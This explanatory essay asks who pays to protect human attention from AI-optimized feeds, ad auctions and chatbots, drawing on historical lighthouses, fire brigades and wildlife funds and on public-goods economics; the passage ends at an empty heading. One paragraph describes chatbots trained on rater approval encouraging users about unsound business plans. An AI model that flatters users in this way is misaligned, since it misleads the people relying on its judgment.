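# Who Bears the Cost of Defending Human Attention from AI Optimization

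## What it means to defend human attention, and who might pay

Attention is the limited time and mental effort a person can give to messages, feeds and conversations. Defending it means reducing capture and manipulation that people did not ask for. The tools for this range from spam filters to national laws, and all of them cost money. In mid-2026 Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein argued in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard that software has owners who are willing to pay to protect it, while human attention has no such owners. Ginis is a professor of mathematics, physics and AI at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at Harvard, and Klein helps govern Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia. They compared the defense of attention with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the AI company and about 50 partners look for serious flaws in important software.

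Ginis and Klein also described a problem that comes before the question of who pays, which is that people often cannot tell that someone has manipulated them. In 2024 fraudsters took $25 million from the Hong Kong operation of Arup, an engineering firm, through a video call on which everyone except the targeted employee was an AI-generated fake. Missing money is easy to notice, but when a belief shifts, people usually justify the change afterwards, if they notice it at all. So nobody complains, adds up the loss, or demands a defense.

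Software also has an intended function, so an engineer can tell when an attacker has subverted it. A mind has no such specification, so it is hard to distinguish exploiting people from legitimately persuading them. Ginis and Klein argue all this without measuring it, and the blindness they describe is only partial. People notice junk mail and pop-up advertisements, and irritation alone is sometimes enough to make them install a filter. They are probably least likely to notice influence that feels pleasant or seems like their own idea.

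### How AI optimization works

AI optimization means using machine learning to adjust content or behavior to increase a measured response, such as clicks, time spent, purchases or approval. The software shows people something, records what they do, and shifts toward whatever drew more of the response, without anyone needing to understand why it worked.

The plainest case is a feed ranker, such as the one on X, formerly Twitter. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how X gathers some 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the main feed. A model predicts how likely the user is to reply to, repost or like each post, and the feed orders the posts by a weighted sum of those probabilities. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from X's 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With those weights,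 a question with a 2 percent chance of a reply, 1 percent of a repost and 10 percent of a like scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A joke with chances of 0.5, 5 and 30 percent scores about 0.27. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the question would now score 0.16 and the joke 0.225. The joke would rank higher because X values replies less, even though the predictions about users are the same.

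Advertising auctions put a price on the same kind of prediction. Google's *The ad auction* explains that when someone searches for "pizza delivery", the system finds the matching advertisements, drops those below a quality threshold, and ranks the rest by a score that combines the advertiser's bid with the advertisement's quality and expected effect. A pizzeria can therefore bid less than a rival, appear above it and pay a lower price. The winner pays per thousand views or per click, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Many advertisers no longer choose their bids by hand. In the systems that *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) analyzes, software sets each bid from the platform's predictions of clicks and purchases. If an order is worth $20 to the pizzeria, a particular person has a 5 percent chance of clicking, and one in ten people who click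 places an order, showing that person the advertisement is worth ten cents.

Training can optimize a chatbot for approval. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two replies, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. If raters tend to prefer encouraging answers, the chatbot becomes more likely to encourage a user who asks whether a business plan is sound, even when the plan is bad. Ginis and Klein describe systems of this type as social engineering without intent, and add that the effects may vary.

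AI optimization raises the metrics it targets. Meta (2025) credited its AI recommendations with increasing time spent in the third quarter of 2025 by 5 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Threads, its text-based network. Those figures don't measure whether users were glad to spend the extra time.

### In what sense nobody owns attention

The owner of a field can keep people off it, charge them to enter, sell it, and sue trespassers. People can do some of this with their attention. They can close an app, buy a filter, or rent their attention to an employer by the hour, as many office workers in effect do. But they mostly cannot charge or sue the companies that take it outside work. Attention is an unowned asset in the sense that it is valuable and people partly control it, but no one holds an enforceable right to it.

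*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) proposes a way to measure what a person loses. Its model includes a user, an "advocate" who wants to put something in front of the user (such as an advertiser or an influencer), and the platform between them. Each item in a feed has some value to the user, and items further down count for less because attention runs out. Under one common weighting, the first item counts in full, the second at 0.63, the third at 0.5 and the fourth at 0.43. Suppose three posts are worth 10, 6 and 4 to a user. In the best order, the feed is worth 10 + 3.8 + 2 = 15.8. If the platform sells the top position to an advertiser whose message is worth nothing to her, the platform gets the money and her posts each move down a place. The feed is then worth 6.3 + 3 + 1.7 = 11.0, or 70 percent of what the platform could have given her. The model calls this share "pull".

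One reply is that the platform has already compensated her with free search, free email or a free feed. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this implicit trade the "attentional bargain", and the argument has some merit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that people who see too many advertisements, or upsetting ones, may stop browsing, which leaves the platform with fewer slots to sell and so gives it a reason for restraint. But the platform sets the terms and can change them. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta showed 14 percent more advertisements and charged 12 percent more for the average one, according to its finance chief, Susan Li, as quoted by the trade site PPC Land. Some of the increase in volume came from new users, and some from what Li called "ad load optimizations", in which users had no say. The threat of leaving also restrains only what users can see, so it does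 little about the detection gap.

The claim that people cannot sue is also too broad. Meta (2026) warned shareholders that a series of US trials over young users might end in a material loss. In August it published *Update on Agreement with Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), and in October Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that billions of dollars in settlements had reduced the company's profit. Courts and public officials can evidently make a platform pay when the law recognizes the injury. An adult who has lost a few hundred evenings to a feed has no comparable claim. Meta counted 3.6 billion daily users in July 2026, and when a loss is spread across that many people, hardly any of them have a reason to hire a lawyer.

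### Three layers of defense

"Attacker" is shorthand for whoever gains from capturing attention, including a company whose software found an effective method that no employee planned. Defenses fall into three layers, which differ in who can supply them.

Self-protection is what people do to defend their own attention, such as installing an ad blocker, silencing notifications, or checking a surprising story before passing it on. The people who spend the money or effort get the benefit, so ordinary markets can supply much of this protection. But it only covers what users control. Someone can hide a post on X, for example, but can't change how much weight the ranking algorithm gives a reply.

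Shared detection produces knowledge that everyone can use, such as lists of spam senders, research on how feeds behave, and tests of whether a chatbot flatters people. Software engineers have a public catalog of known flaws, the CVE database, but the security writer cptkj complains in *Intro to Reality Pentesting* that minds have "no CVE database, patch cycle, or incident response protocol". Detection also depends on how much the attacker lets outsiders see. X voluntarily published much of its feed code, yet Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system relies on a model, list or setting that X left out. The components that decide which posts to filter and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect, so outside researchers could not reconstruct the decisions that matter most to users.

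Restraining the attacker means limiting what it may do or making it more expensive to do. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Some restraints would cost platforms little. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and simulated changes to it. Adjusting the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts that link to low-credibility sources, and sometimes made the problem worse. They also simulated a gate that holds a post back until the model predicts enough replies and quotations, which are responses that take some thought. The gate moved exposure away from low-credibility sources with no loss of overall engagement. X's current system uses a newer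 prediction model, so the effect on the live feed could differ. Only X can install this gate, even if its users are willing to pay for it.

### The economics of a spam filter

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by whether a supplier can shut out people who do not pay. An openly posted list of spam senders is a public good, because one mail server's use takes nothing from the others, and servers whose owners contribute nothing can use it too. If a company puts the same list inside a paid email service, it becomes a club good, which subscribers share without using it up and nonsubscribers cannot use. A common-pool resource is hard to close to anyone, like the open list, but each use depletes it. People's willingness to open messages from strangers is an example, because each piece of junk mail slightly reduces it for all senders, including honest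 ones.

Sending a million messages costs a spammer very little, but if each recipient takes two seconds to delete one, the mailing uses up 23 days of human time. That lost time is an externality, an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when someone reports a spam message and so improves the filter for strangers. Free riding means enjoying a protection that others maintain. An email company free rides if it downloads the open list every night but never adds to it, and if enough companies do this, the list goes stale. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that when the price on the web is zero, people tend to produce less of a public good than would be best for society, and that this applies to tools for sorting and filtering content as much as to content itself.

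A liability rule settles who must pay for a loss once it has happened. If the law made email providers repay customers who lost money to fraudulent messages, providers would have a reason to improve their filters. The usual argument for making the provider liable is that it is the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because it runs one filter for millions of people. A Pigouvian tax would instead charge the sender an amount equal to the harm done to others, so a tax on each junk message would make the spammer pay for those two seconds of the recipient's time.

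Economists use the word incidence for who finally bears a cost, which may not be the party that receives the bill. Email providers often pay for filtering from the whole service's revenue, an arrangement known as bundling. If a provider then raises its subscription price, its users have paid for the filter. If it adds advertisements to the inbox instead, the burden still falls on users, because the ads take up some of the attention the filter was meant to protect.

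### The possible payers

Users are the obvious candidates. They will pay to get rid of something that annoys them, but they are much less willing to pay for protection from a danger they cannot see, and they rarely pay to protect strangers. Service providers pay when an attack drives customers away or costs them money directly. An email company therefore fights spam fairly reliably, but a company that sells the attention its feed collects has no such reason to defend users against the feed.

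Attackers could pay too, through taxes, fines, damages or the expense of obeying a rule, but somebody else has to compel them and bear the cost of doing so. Taxpayers can fund research and regulators, and free riding is not a problem because tax is compulsory. However, this funding depends on officials believing that the harm is real, and it is hard to win a budget to address a harm that victims do not notice. Volunteers and donors can maintain a blocklist or write a free ad blocker without a business case, but only for as long as they have the time and goodwill.

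The later sections compare these payers through cases, the earliest of which predate computers. Each case ends with who paid, why, and what they left undefended.

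## Lighthouses, fire brigades and wildlife: who paid before computers

People had to find ways to pay for shared protection long before email filters existed. There are good records of how English lighthouses, London fire brigades and American wildlife conservation were funded, and in each case lasting protection depended on someone having a practical way to collect the money.

### Lighthouses

The lighthouse is economists' standard example of a public good, because one ship's use of the light leaves no less for others and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who has not paid. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses for personal gain without a compulsory levy, because no one could make ships at sea pay a toll. Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory of public goods its modern form, repeated the point in his textbook.

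In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, the economist Ronald Coase (1974) complained that none of these writers had studied how anyone actually paid for a lighthouse. Ships are hard to bill at sea, but most end up in a port, where English lighthouse owners had been collecting fees since the 1600s. A would-be builder gathered signatures from shipowners and merchants who said they would benefit from a light and were willing to pay for it. The Crown then granted a patent, a legal right to build the lighthouse and charge ships a set rate per ton. When a ship docked, an agent, often a customs officer, worked out from its route which lights it had passed and charged for each one.

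Trinity House, a seamen's guild that Henry VIII chartered in 1514, had official responsibility for the marks sailors steered by, but it was reluctant to spend its own money on lighthouses. In 1614 some 300 shipmasters, owners and fishermen asked it to build a lighthouse at Winterton, and it seems to have done nothing. Between 1610 and 1675 it built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten.

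Investing in a lighthouse could be very risky. A petition for one on the Eddystone rocks, 14 miles off Plymouth, reached the Admiralty in 1665, and Trinity House commented that the job could hardly be done. Henry Winstanley agreed to take it on in 1696, in return for all the profits for five years and half of them for the next fifty. He finished the lighthouse in 1699. Four years later a storm destroyed it and killed him. He had spent £8,000 and taken in £4,000. Two more investors still came forward, on better terms. They got a 99-year lease at £100 a year, with the right to all the profits. Their lighthouse stood from 1709 until it burned down in 1755, and the next holders of the lease paid for a stone replacement.

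By 1820 England and Wales had 46 lighthouses, 34 of them built by private individuals. Some owners made a lot of money. According to The World Lighthouse Hub, the 1714 patent for the Skerries, a rock off Anglesey, let its holder charge ships a penny a ton in exchange for £5 a year to the Crown. In 1836 Parliament empowered Trinity House to buy out the remaining private owners. The Skerries alone cost £445,000 of a total of just under £1.2 million.

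Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, with the government only creating and enforcing a property right. He also thought it was good that users paid, because shipowners who had to pay for a new light would support it only if they expected it to be worth the money, and they watched the budget.

One of his critics, Van Zandt, argued in 1993 that private owners succeeded only because the state made ships pay in port and protected the owners' rights, according to *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021). A lighthouse owner could not withhold the beam the way a baker can withhold a loaf, and a captain owed the toll whether or not he had wanted the light. That made the toll much closer to a tax than to a price. One hermit tried to keep a light on charity but soon needed a steadier income, so he got the mayor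 of Hull to petition the king for the right to collect dues from every ship entering the harbor.

At least one case is awkward for Van Zandt. *The Lightship in Economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) examines the Nore lightship, a moored vessel carrying a lamp, which began work in the Thames estuary in 1731. The paper finds that the lightship made a profit without government help in collecting payment. It also blames Trinity House for restricting private lightships, arguing that this raised prices and later gave Parliament an excuse to nationalize. But the Nore was on the way in and out of London, so its owner dealt with ships using one very large port. Voluntary payments would probably have been harder to collect for a light on a rock that ships passed on the way to dozens of different harbors.

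Private owners also charged more than Trinity House did. Bogart, Dunn and colleagues, in *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, analyzed figures that a parliamentary committee gathered in 1834. The average private light charged 0.672 pence per ton in 1832, against 0.392 for the average Trinity House light. A 200-ton ship therefore owed about 11 shillings for passing a private light and six and a half for passing one of Trinity House's. Private lights kept 77 percent of their revenue after collection and maintenance costs, and Trinity House's kept 45 percent. Part of the gap in rates could be due to age, since private lights were on average a century older and the Crown had fixed many of their rates before trade grew. But Trinity House's rates were still at least a third lower after the researchers allowed for age and location. Trinity House's larger scale also made collection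 cheaper. It needed 102 collection accounts for 39 lights, while ten private owners had 682 among them.

Harbor authorities paid for lights in a third way, an early case of bundling. They charged ships one fee for entering port, which covered the piers and docks as well as the light. Bogart and colleagues found that harbor lights cost the least to maintain per mile of visibility. But a port had little reason to light the way for ships going elsewhere, and harbor lights were also the weakest, with an average range of about 10 miles against 17.5 for private lights. Nearly half of them operated only part of the time.

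The buyout of 1836 brought shipowners little immediate relief because Trinity House had borrowed the money against future dues, which did not fall until it had paid off the loans after 1848. The historian James Taylor, in *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State*, argues that reformers objected on moral as well as financial grounds because they thought it wrong for individuals to profit from such a service at the public's expense.

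Ships still pay for British lighthouses through dues charged in port. The dues raised £90.3 million in the United Kingdom in 2024–25, according to the General Lighthouse Fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2026), which uses the term "hypothecated tax", meaning a tax reserved for one purpose. In *Updating light dues payment rates* (2026), the transport minister Keir Mather set the rate for 2026–27 at 46 pence per net ton. At that rate, a ship of 20,000 net tons pays £9,200 a visit, for up to nine voyages a year.

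Shipowners have paid for the lights throughout, because the state could charge them in port. Ships that pass Britain without calling there use the lights without paying. Before the buyout, the lights also tended to be where the paying traffic was. In 1831 coverage was best in the southeast, near London, and good along parts of the coast near Newcastle and Liverpool. Elsewhere it was often poorer. In 1854, a particularly bad year, 987 wrecks killed 1,549 people, most of them within sight of land, though missing lights were only one possible cause.

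### London's fire brigades

Companies began to sell fire insurance in London after the Great Fire of 1666, and several of them soon ran fire brigades. The Hand in Hand, one of the oldest, started in 1696. A brigade could save an insurer money. Suppose a company insures a thousand houses for £500 each, and ten burn down in a typical year, so it pays out £5,000. A brigade that could save half of those houses would be worth having if it cost less than £2,500 a year. The company didn't need to charge anyone for putting out a fire, because policyholders had already paid through their premiums.

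The brigades also protected people their companies did not insure. Fire spreads, so a company that insured one house had good reason to put out a fire next door, even if the neighbor was uninsured or had bought a policy from a rival. Each company therefore paid for some protection that benefited its competitors. In 1833 ten insurance company brigades merged into the London Fire Engine Establishment, which shared the cost among the insurers. Its superintendent was James Braidwood, who had founded a municipal fire service in Edinburgh.

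The merger could not make uninsured owners contribute or protect the insurers from a very large fire. On June 22, 1861, a fire started in a warehouse at Cotton's Wharf on Tooley Street, near London Bridge. It burned for two weeks, killed Braidwood and caused about £2 million of damage. Insurers faced claims of around £1.25 million and raised premiums so sharply that local merchants set up their own insurance company, Commercial Union, within three months.

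London's established insurers paid for the fire brigade, but a newcomer could sell policies in the city without contributing. If the established insurers charged enough to cover both claims and the brigade, they could lose customers to a newcomer. Meanwhile, the city and its warehouses were growing. In 1862 the insurers told the government that they no longer wanted to be responsible for London's fire protection. The Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act of 1865 created a public brigade, funded mainly from local property taxes, with smaller contributions from the Treasury and the insurers.

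The insurers kept some of their firefighting work. In 1865 they formed the London Salvage Corps, which rescued goods from burning buildings and protected them from water damage, and they kept it going until 1984. Ratepayers took over the work that helped everybody, while insurers went on paying for the work that reduced their own claims.

For well over a century, policyholders paid for much of London's fire protection through insurers who wanted to limit their losses. These insurers covered buildings and goods, so they had little financial reason to rescue a lodger who had insured nothing, even if they had insured his landlord's house. Rescuing people from upper floors was largely left to a charity, the Society for the Protection of Life from Fire, which kept escape ladders around the city.

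### American wildlife

A wild deer in the United States has no private owner, so a landowner who feeds one through the winter may see a neighbor shoot it in the fall. The Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration Act of 1937 funds wildlife protection with a federal tax on guns and ammunition. The tax is 11 percent of the wholesale price for long guns and ammunition and 10 percent for handguns, according to *Gun Industry Delivers Almost $900 Million for Nationwide Conservation* (2025). Manufacturers and importers pay the tax, but buyers presumably bear much of it through higher prices.

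The Treasury collects the money and passes it to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which gives it to state agencies the following year. The Service allocates half of the main fund by land area and half by the number of licensed hunters, and no state can receive more than 5 percent. Alaska and Texas both reached that limit in 2026, at about $34 million each.

Pittman-Robertson wildlife restoration funding totaled $842.4 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Final Apportionment of Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration Funds for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That was 8 percent less than the $914.4 million listed in the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *2025 Apportionment for the Wildlife Restoration Act (WR)* (2025). The amount rises and falls with sales of guns and ammunition, regardless of how wildlife is doing. However, Congress does not need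 to renew the fund, according to the Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies' *The Association Commends the Distribution of Funding*. A similar program for sport fish, funded by taxes on fishing equipment and motorboat fuel, needs renewal every five years. It distributed $442.9 million in 2026.

The tax applies to guns bought for hunting, target shooting or self-defense (The Shooting Wire, 2026), so someone who buys a pistol for home protection helps pay for elk habitat. A birdwatcher who buys binoculars pays nothing through it, despite having a more obvious interest in wildlife.

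States may spend the money on wild birds and mammals of any kind, and the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation counts more than 500 species that biologists study or manage with it. Land bought for ducks also shelters herons. But critics have long complained that the money favors the species people hunt. The formula gives a state a larger grant for having more licensed hunters, and states may spend some of the money on recruiting them. An agency that improves the deer herd can therefore expect more license holders and a larger grant, but saving a rare bat brings no such increase.

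Congress introduced separate State Wildlife Grants for species in the greatest need of conservation, hunted or not, but these are much smaller. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave Alabama $872,634 from them in 2026, according to its *Final Apportionment of State Wildlife Grants for Fiscal Year 2026*, and 22 times as much from Pittman-Robertson. In California the ratio was about 9 to 1. These figures do not show how much of the Pittman-Robertson money went to game animals, but they show how little a state receives when there is no product to tax.

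Gun and ammunition buyers have paid for wildlife conservation because Congress could collect the tax from a fairly small number of companies, and hunters had a reason to support the arrangement. There is no comparable source of money for frogs, butterflies and wildflowers. They may benefit when a state protects a marsh for ducks, but the fund covers only birds, mammals and their habitats.

### Where someone can collect payment

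These defenses all depended on having a place to collect payment, which was the port for ships, the insurance office for property owners, and the factory or customs post for gun buyers. In each case, someone also had enough at stake to make the arrangement worth setting up. A shipowner could lose a vessel, an insurer could lose a year's profits in one fire, and hunters could run out of animals to hunt.

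Payment had to be collected where it was hard to avoid. London's property owners could go without insurance and still get some protection from the insurers' fire brigades, which is one reason the arrangement broke down and a property tax replaced it. A captain bound for London could not avoid paying at the port. Apart from the Nore lightship, which may have been a special case, the brigades were the only one of these defenses that did not rely on the state to make anyone pay.

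The people who paid did not always closely match the people who benefited, as the pistol buyer shows. This matters for attention because the people who need protection are scattered and hard to charge. Advertisers already buy space in auctions run by Google or Meta, so a government could bill them there. That would miss anyone who posts a misleading story for free. It is also hard to find anyone with a stake as concentrated as an insurer's.

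### Fish on the open sea

Fish stocks on the high seas have been poorly protected, even though the potential payers are easy to identify. Beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, no country has exclusive fishing rights. Suppose 50 boats share a stock, and every ton of fish that one captain leaves in the water becomes 1.2 tons by the next season. If the boats then catch equal shares of it, he gets back 24 kilograms. Each captain therefore does better to catch the whole ton now, even though all of them would gain if everyone waited.

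His boat has to land its catch somewhere, which seems to provide a collection point like the one for lighthouses, but he can sell the fish in another country's port or transfer them at sea to a refrigerated cargo ship. If his government imposes a strict quota, the boat's owner may be able to register it in a country that has not agreed to one. Coase raised a version of this problem about foreign ships that pass British lighthouses without calling at a British port. He asked which government was supposed to make them pay, and there was no obvious answer.

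Governments fund regional bodies that set catch limits for some species, mainly because their own fleets depend on them. These bodies generally rely on each member to police its own boats, and they have often done less for the sharks and turtles that die in the nets by accident. A group of Pacific island countries with tuna-rich waters was an exception. Foreign fleets buy licenses to fish there, and from 2010 the islands made it a condition of those licenses that the boats stay out of certain nearby areas of the high seas. The islands had no right to close those areas to everyone, but they could keep their licensees out because the boats needed access to the islands' own waters.

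## Why economists expect too little defense: models from 1954 to 2009

Samuelson's lighthouse illustrated a theory he had published in 1954, in an article of two and a half pages (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). Samuelson contrasted private goods, such as bread, with collective goods, now usually called public goods. A shopper decides whether to buy another loaf by comparing its price with what it is worth to her. With a collective good, everybody gets the extra unit at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of what it is worth to all of them.

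Those amounts are hard to find out. If a town asks residents how much they value a public good and bills them accordingly, each has a reason to name a low figure, because it shrinks their bill and one person's answer barely affects what the town provides. Economists later added to the standard definition of a public good that people who do not pay cannot be shut out, largely through the work of another economist, Richard Musgrave.

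Suppose a shared filter against fraudulent messages costs $20,000 and saves each of 1,000 people $50. The filter is worth $50,000 in total, but no one will build it alone, because that would mean spending $20,000 to save $50. If everyone paid $20, each person would be $30 better off. But each would do better still by letting the others pay, and if 300 people do that, the group raises only $14,000.

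A provider that captures the full $50 benefit from each of more than 400 users will build the $20,000 filter. But capturing the full benefit is difficult. If the filter lets an email company charge only $15 more per user, the company needs more than 1,333 users to cover the cost, and there are only 1,000. Even a large provider may therefore not build a worthwhile filter, because it earns too little of the benefit as revenue.

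Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to politics in 1965. Contrary to what many political scientists had assumed, he argued that large groups with a common interest usually fail to organize, because members get the benefit whether or not they help. A wheat farmer who gives nothing to the campaign for a tariff on imported wheat still gets the higher price. A small group has a better chance, since one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort alone.

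This matters when a few people gain from something that costs many others a little. Suppose one sender earns $15,000 from the messages that the filter would stop. He would spend up to that much on evading the filter, or on lobbying against a law that required one, while no recipient has more than $50 at stake. He may well win, even though the recipients' combined loss is more than three times his gain. Olson also explained how some large groups organize. American farm organizations sold their members insurance and other services, and could use the proceeds to pay for lobbying. Bundling a spam filter with an email account works in much the same way.

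### How individual efforts add up

Samuelson's theory treats the total supply of a public good as the sum of what individuals contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, person *i* gains *v* if the system works and pays *c* per unit of their own effort, *x*. The chance that the system works, *P*, rises with the combined effort, *F*, but each further unit adds less. Each person tries to maximize *P(F)·v − c·x*, and the outcome depends on how *F* is calculated from individual efforts.

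For example, let *P = F/(1 + F)*, so that one unit of effort makes the system work half the time and three units make it work 75 percent of the time. Each of 100 people gains $4 if the system works and pays $1 per unit of effort.

| Case | Combined effort, *F* | What 100 self-interested people do | What would be best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Sum of everyone's *x* | 1 unit between them; works 50% of the time | 19 units between them; works 95% of the time |
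| Weakest link | Smallest *x* | Anything from 0 to 1 unit each; works 0 to 50% of the time | 1 unit each; works 50% of the time |
| Best shot | Largest *x* | One person supplies 1 unit; works 50% of the time | One person supplies 19 units; works 95% of the time |

Under total effort, a second unit would raise the chance of success from 50 to 67 percent. That increase is worth about $67 to the group but only about 67 cents to one person, who would have to pay $1 for it, so nobody supplies the second unit. Adding people does not help, because the group still stops at one unit while the amount it ought to supply keeps growing. If people differ, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. That person may not be the one with the lowest cost. For example, a bank with a lot to lose from fraud could end up running checks that a phone company could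 have run for less.

People gain nothing by free riding under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who does less weakens the system he relies on. People match the lowest effort, so they may all settle at a low level. One person can cause this. If effort costs 99 people $1 a unit and one person $4, that person supplies nothing and the system fails for everybody, although the best level of effort for the group has hardly changed. The other 99 would gain by paying him to do his part.

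In the best-shot case, one person works and 99 free ride. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and larger under best shot. In Varian's version, best shot does no worse than total effort, because a single person does the work in both. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found experimental support for Hirshleifer's ordering in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Players contributed in turn under each rule, and free riding was lowest for the weakest link and highest for best shot, as they had predicted. They also noted that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

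The layers of cognitive defense resemble these rules, though they do not each fit one. Shared detection is often a best-shot problem. One careful published study of how a feed exploits its users serves everyone, so each possible funder can wait for another to pay. A list of spam senders is closer to a total-effort problem because it improves with every report.

Self-protection can become a weakest-link problem inside an organization. The fraudsters who robbed Arup needed to convince only one employee who could send money. Restraining the attacker has the same weakness when countries set rules separately, since a company may be able to operate from the most lenient country, as fishing boats do. A country whose users are valuable enough can avoid this problem by requiring companies that do business there to follow its rules.

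### Moving first, and fighting back

Free riding is easier for someone who can commit to it in advance. Suppose a working blocklist is worth $9,000 to a large email company and $4,000 to a university, and each unit of effort costs either of them $1,000. If they decide at the same time, the company supplies two units, the list works two-thirds of the time, and the company nets $4,000.

If the company first announces, credibly, that it will do nothing, the university's best response is to supply one unit. The list then works only half the time, but the company gains $4,500 without spending anything. Varian showed that under total effort, taking turns never produces more reliability than deciding simultaneously and sometimes produces less. He recommended that whoever has less to gain relative to cost go first.

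He also considered an attacker who responds, with the outcome depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost per unit of effort to value at stake, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep him there.

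In the filter example, suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1. One user has a ratio of 1 to 50, the sender has 1 to 15,000, and all the users together have 1 to 50,000. Users acting separately would wear themselves out, but together they would drive the sender off. If AI software cuts the sender's cost per unit to 10 cents, the sender's ratio falls to 1 to 150,000 and the sender beats even the combined users, unless their costs fall too.

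### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to keep the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them low. One way is to make the cheapest cost avoider bear the loss, whether or not that party was at fault. Suppose a customer can check whether an invoice is genuine with a phone call that takes $5 worth of her time, and her email company can check it automatically for a cent. Calabresi's rule would make the company bear the loss from a fake invoice.

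Varian showed that under total effort, the best result comes from fining the party with the lowest cost of effort an amount equal to everyone else's losses. A provider that serves 300 of the 1,000 people in the filter example stands to gain at most $15,000, so it will not build the filter. It would build the filter if it also had to cover the $35,000 that the other 700 people lose without one.

Under the weakest-link rule, making one party pay for every failure does not work, because the system also depends on the other parties. Courts instead need a negligence rule, under which they set a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay. Varian also warned that generous compensation could encourage people to seek injury, and that each failure might attract many plaintiffs hoping for the largest possible payment.

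Both rules require a harm that a court can price, which is realistic for a stolen payment but much less so for an unnoticed change of belief. The cheapest cost avoider may also be the platform that profits from the capture. That platform would then have the concentrated stake that Olson described, and a strong reason to fight the rule.

### Attention as a common-pool resource

Anderson and de Palma (2009), in *Information congestion*, modeled attention as a common-pool resource that recipients ration by reading only some of what arrives.

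A small example illustrates their argument. Suppose 100 firms might write to a household. The first firm would earn 99 cents if the household read its letter, the second 98 cents, and so on down to nothing, and each letter is worth as much to the household as to its sender. The household cannot tell unopened letters apart. The first letter it opens takes 2 cents' worth of effort, the second 4 cents' worth, and so on, and it stops when the next one would take more effort than the average letter is worth.

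If postage is 7.5 cents, 80 firms send letters. The average letter is worth about 60 cents to the household, so it opens 30 of them. The 80th firm has a 30 in 80 chance of earning 20 cents, which on average exactly covers its postage, so the 81st firm stays out. If postage rises to 60 cents, only 40 firms send letters, but the average letter is now worth about 80 cents and the household opens all 40. The household reads more mail because sending it costs more, and its gain, after subtracting the effort of reading, rises from about $9 to about $16.

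The senders' combined profit falls from about $12 to $8, but postage revenue rises by $18, from $6 to $24. Sharing the extra revenue equally among the 100 firms would leave them all better off. Van Zandt's *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004) similarly finds that when communication is cheap, a tax on messages benefits all the senders if they get the revenue back, or if they know enough about who is likely to be interested. He explains that the tax moves the job of screening from recipients to senders, who already know what is in the message, so a roofer who has to pay 60 cents a letter, for example, will stop writing to people who rent.

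Anderson and de Palma found a limit to the benefits of higher charges and called it "Gresham's law of junk mail". Higher postage helps a household only if the letters that are most profitable to send are also reasonably good to receive. A fraudster who expects $500 from each victim can afford a stamp that a local choir cannot, so a higher price may drive out the choir first. In the extreme case, the household expects only bad mail and stops opening it. A charge also does harm where there is no congestion, because people receive less mail when they would gladly have read more.

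They also concluded, less intuitively, that too many people opt out when they can, as with telemarketing under the American Do Not Call list. Suppose each letter causes the household in the example 20 cents of annoyance, whether or not it opens the letter. At the lower postage, 80 letters cause $16 of annoyance and bring $9 of benefit, so the household opts out and gains $7. It ignores the $12 of profit that the firms lose. Letting people choose is still better than banning the messages altogether.

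That result counts a dollar of the senders' profit as a dollar of benefit to society. This is reasonable if the letters tell people about things they want. If the profit comes from misleading or pestering people, much of it is money taken from the recipients, and the case that too many people opt out is much weaker. Anderson and de Palma acknowledged that the welfare economics of persuasive advertising is more contentious than that of purely informative advertising.

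Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff proposed in 2003 that people set their own price for accepting a telemarketing call. Anderson and de Palma showed that such a person would act as a small monopolist and set the price too high. If calls are a moderate nuisance, a telephone company that charges the callers produces a better overall result than personal pricing does, though the company gets the money instead of the person called.

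A more general argument is that ownership can waste a resource. *The tradeoff of the commons* (McAfee and Miller, 2011) uses the example of picnic tables in a park. Reservations save people a wasted trip, but a table can stand empty when the person who booked it decides not to come. If visitors do not know in advance how much they will want a table, and the trip takes little time or money, leaving the tables open to all works at least as well as taking reservations.

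### Hidden trackers in cars

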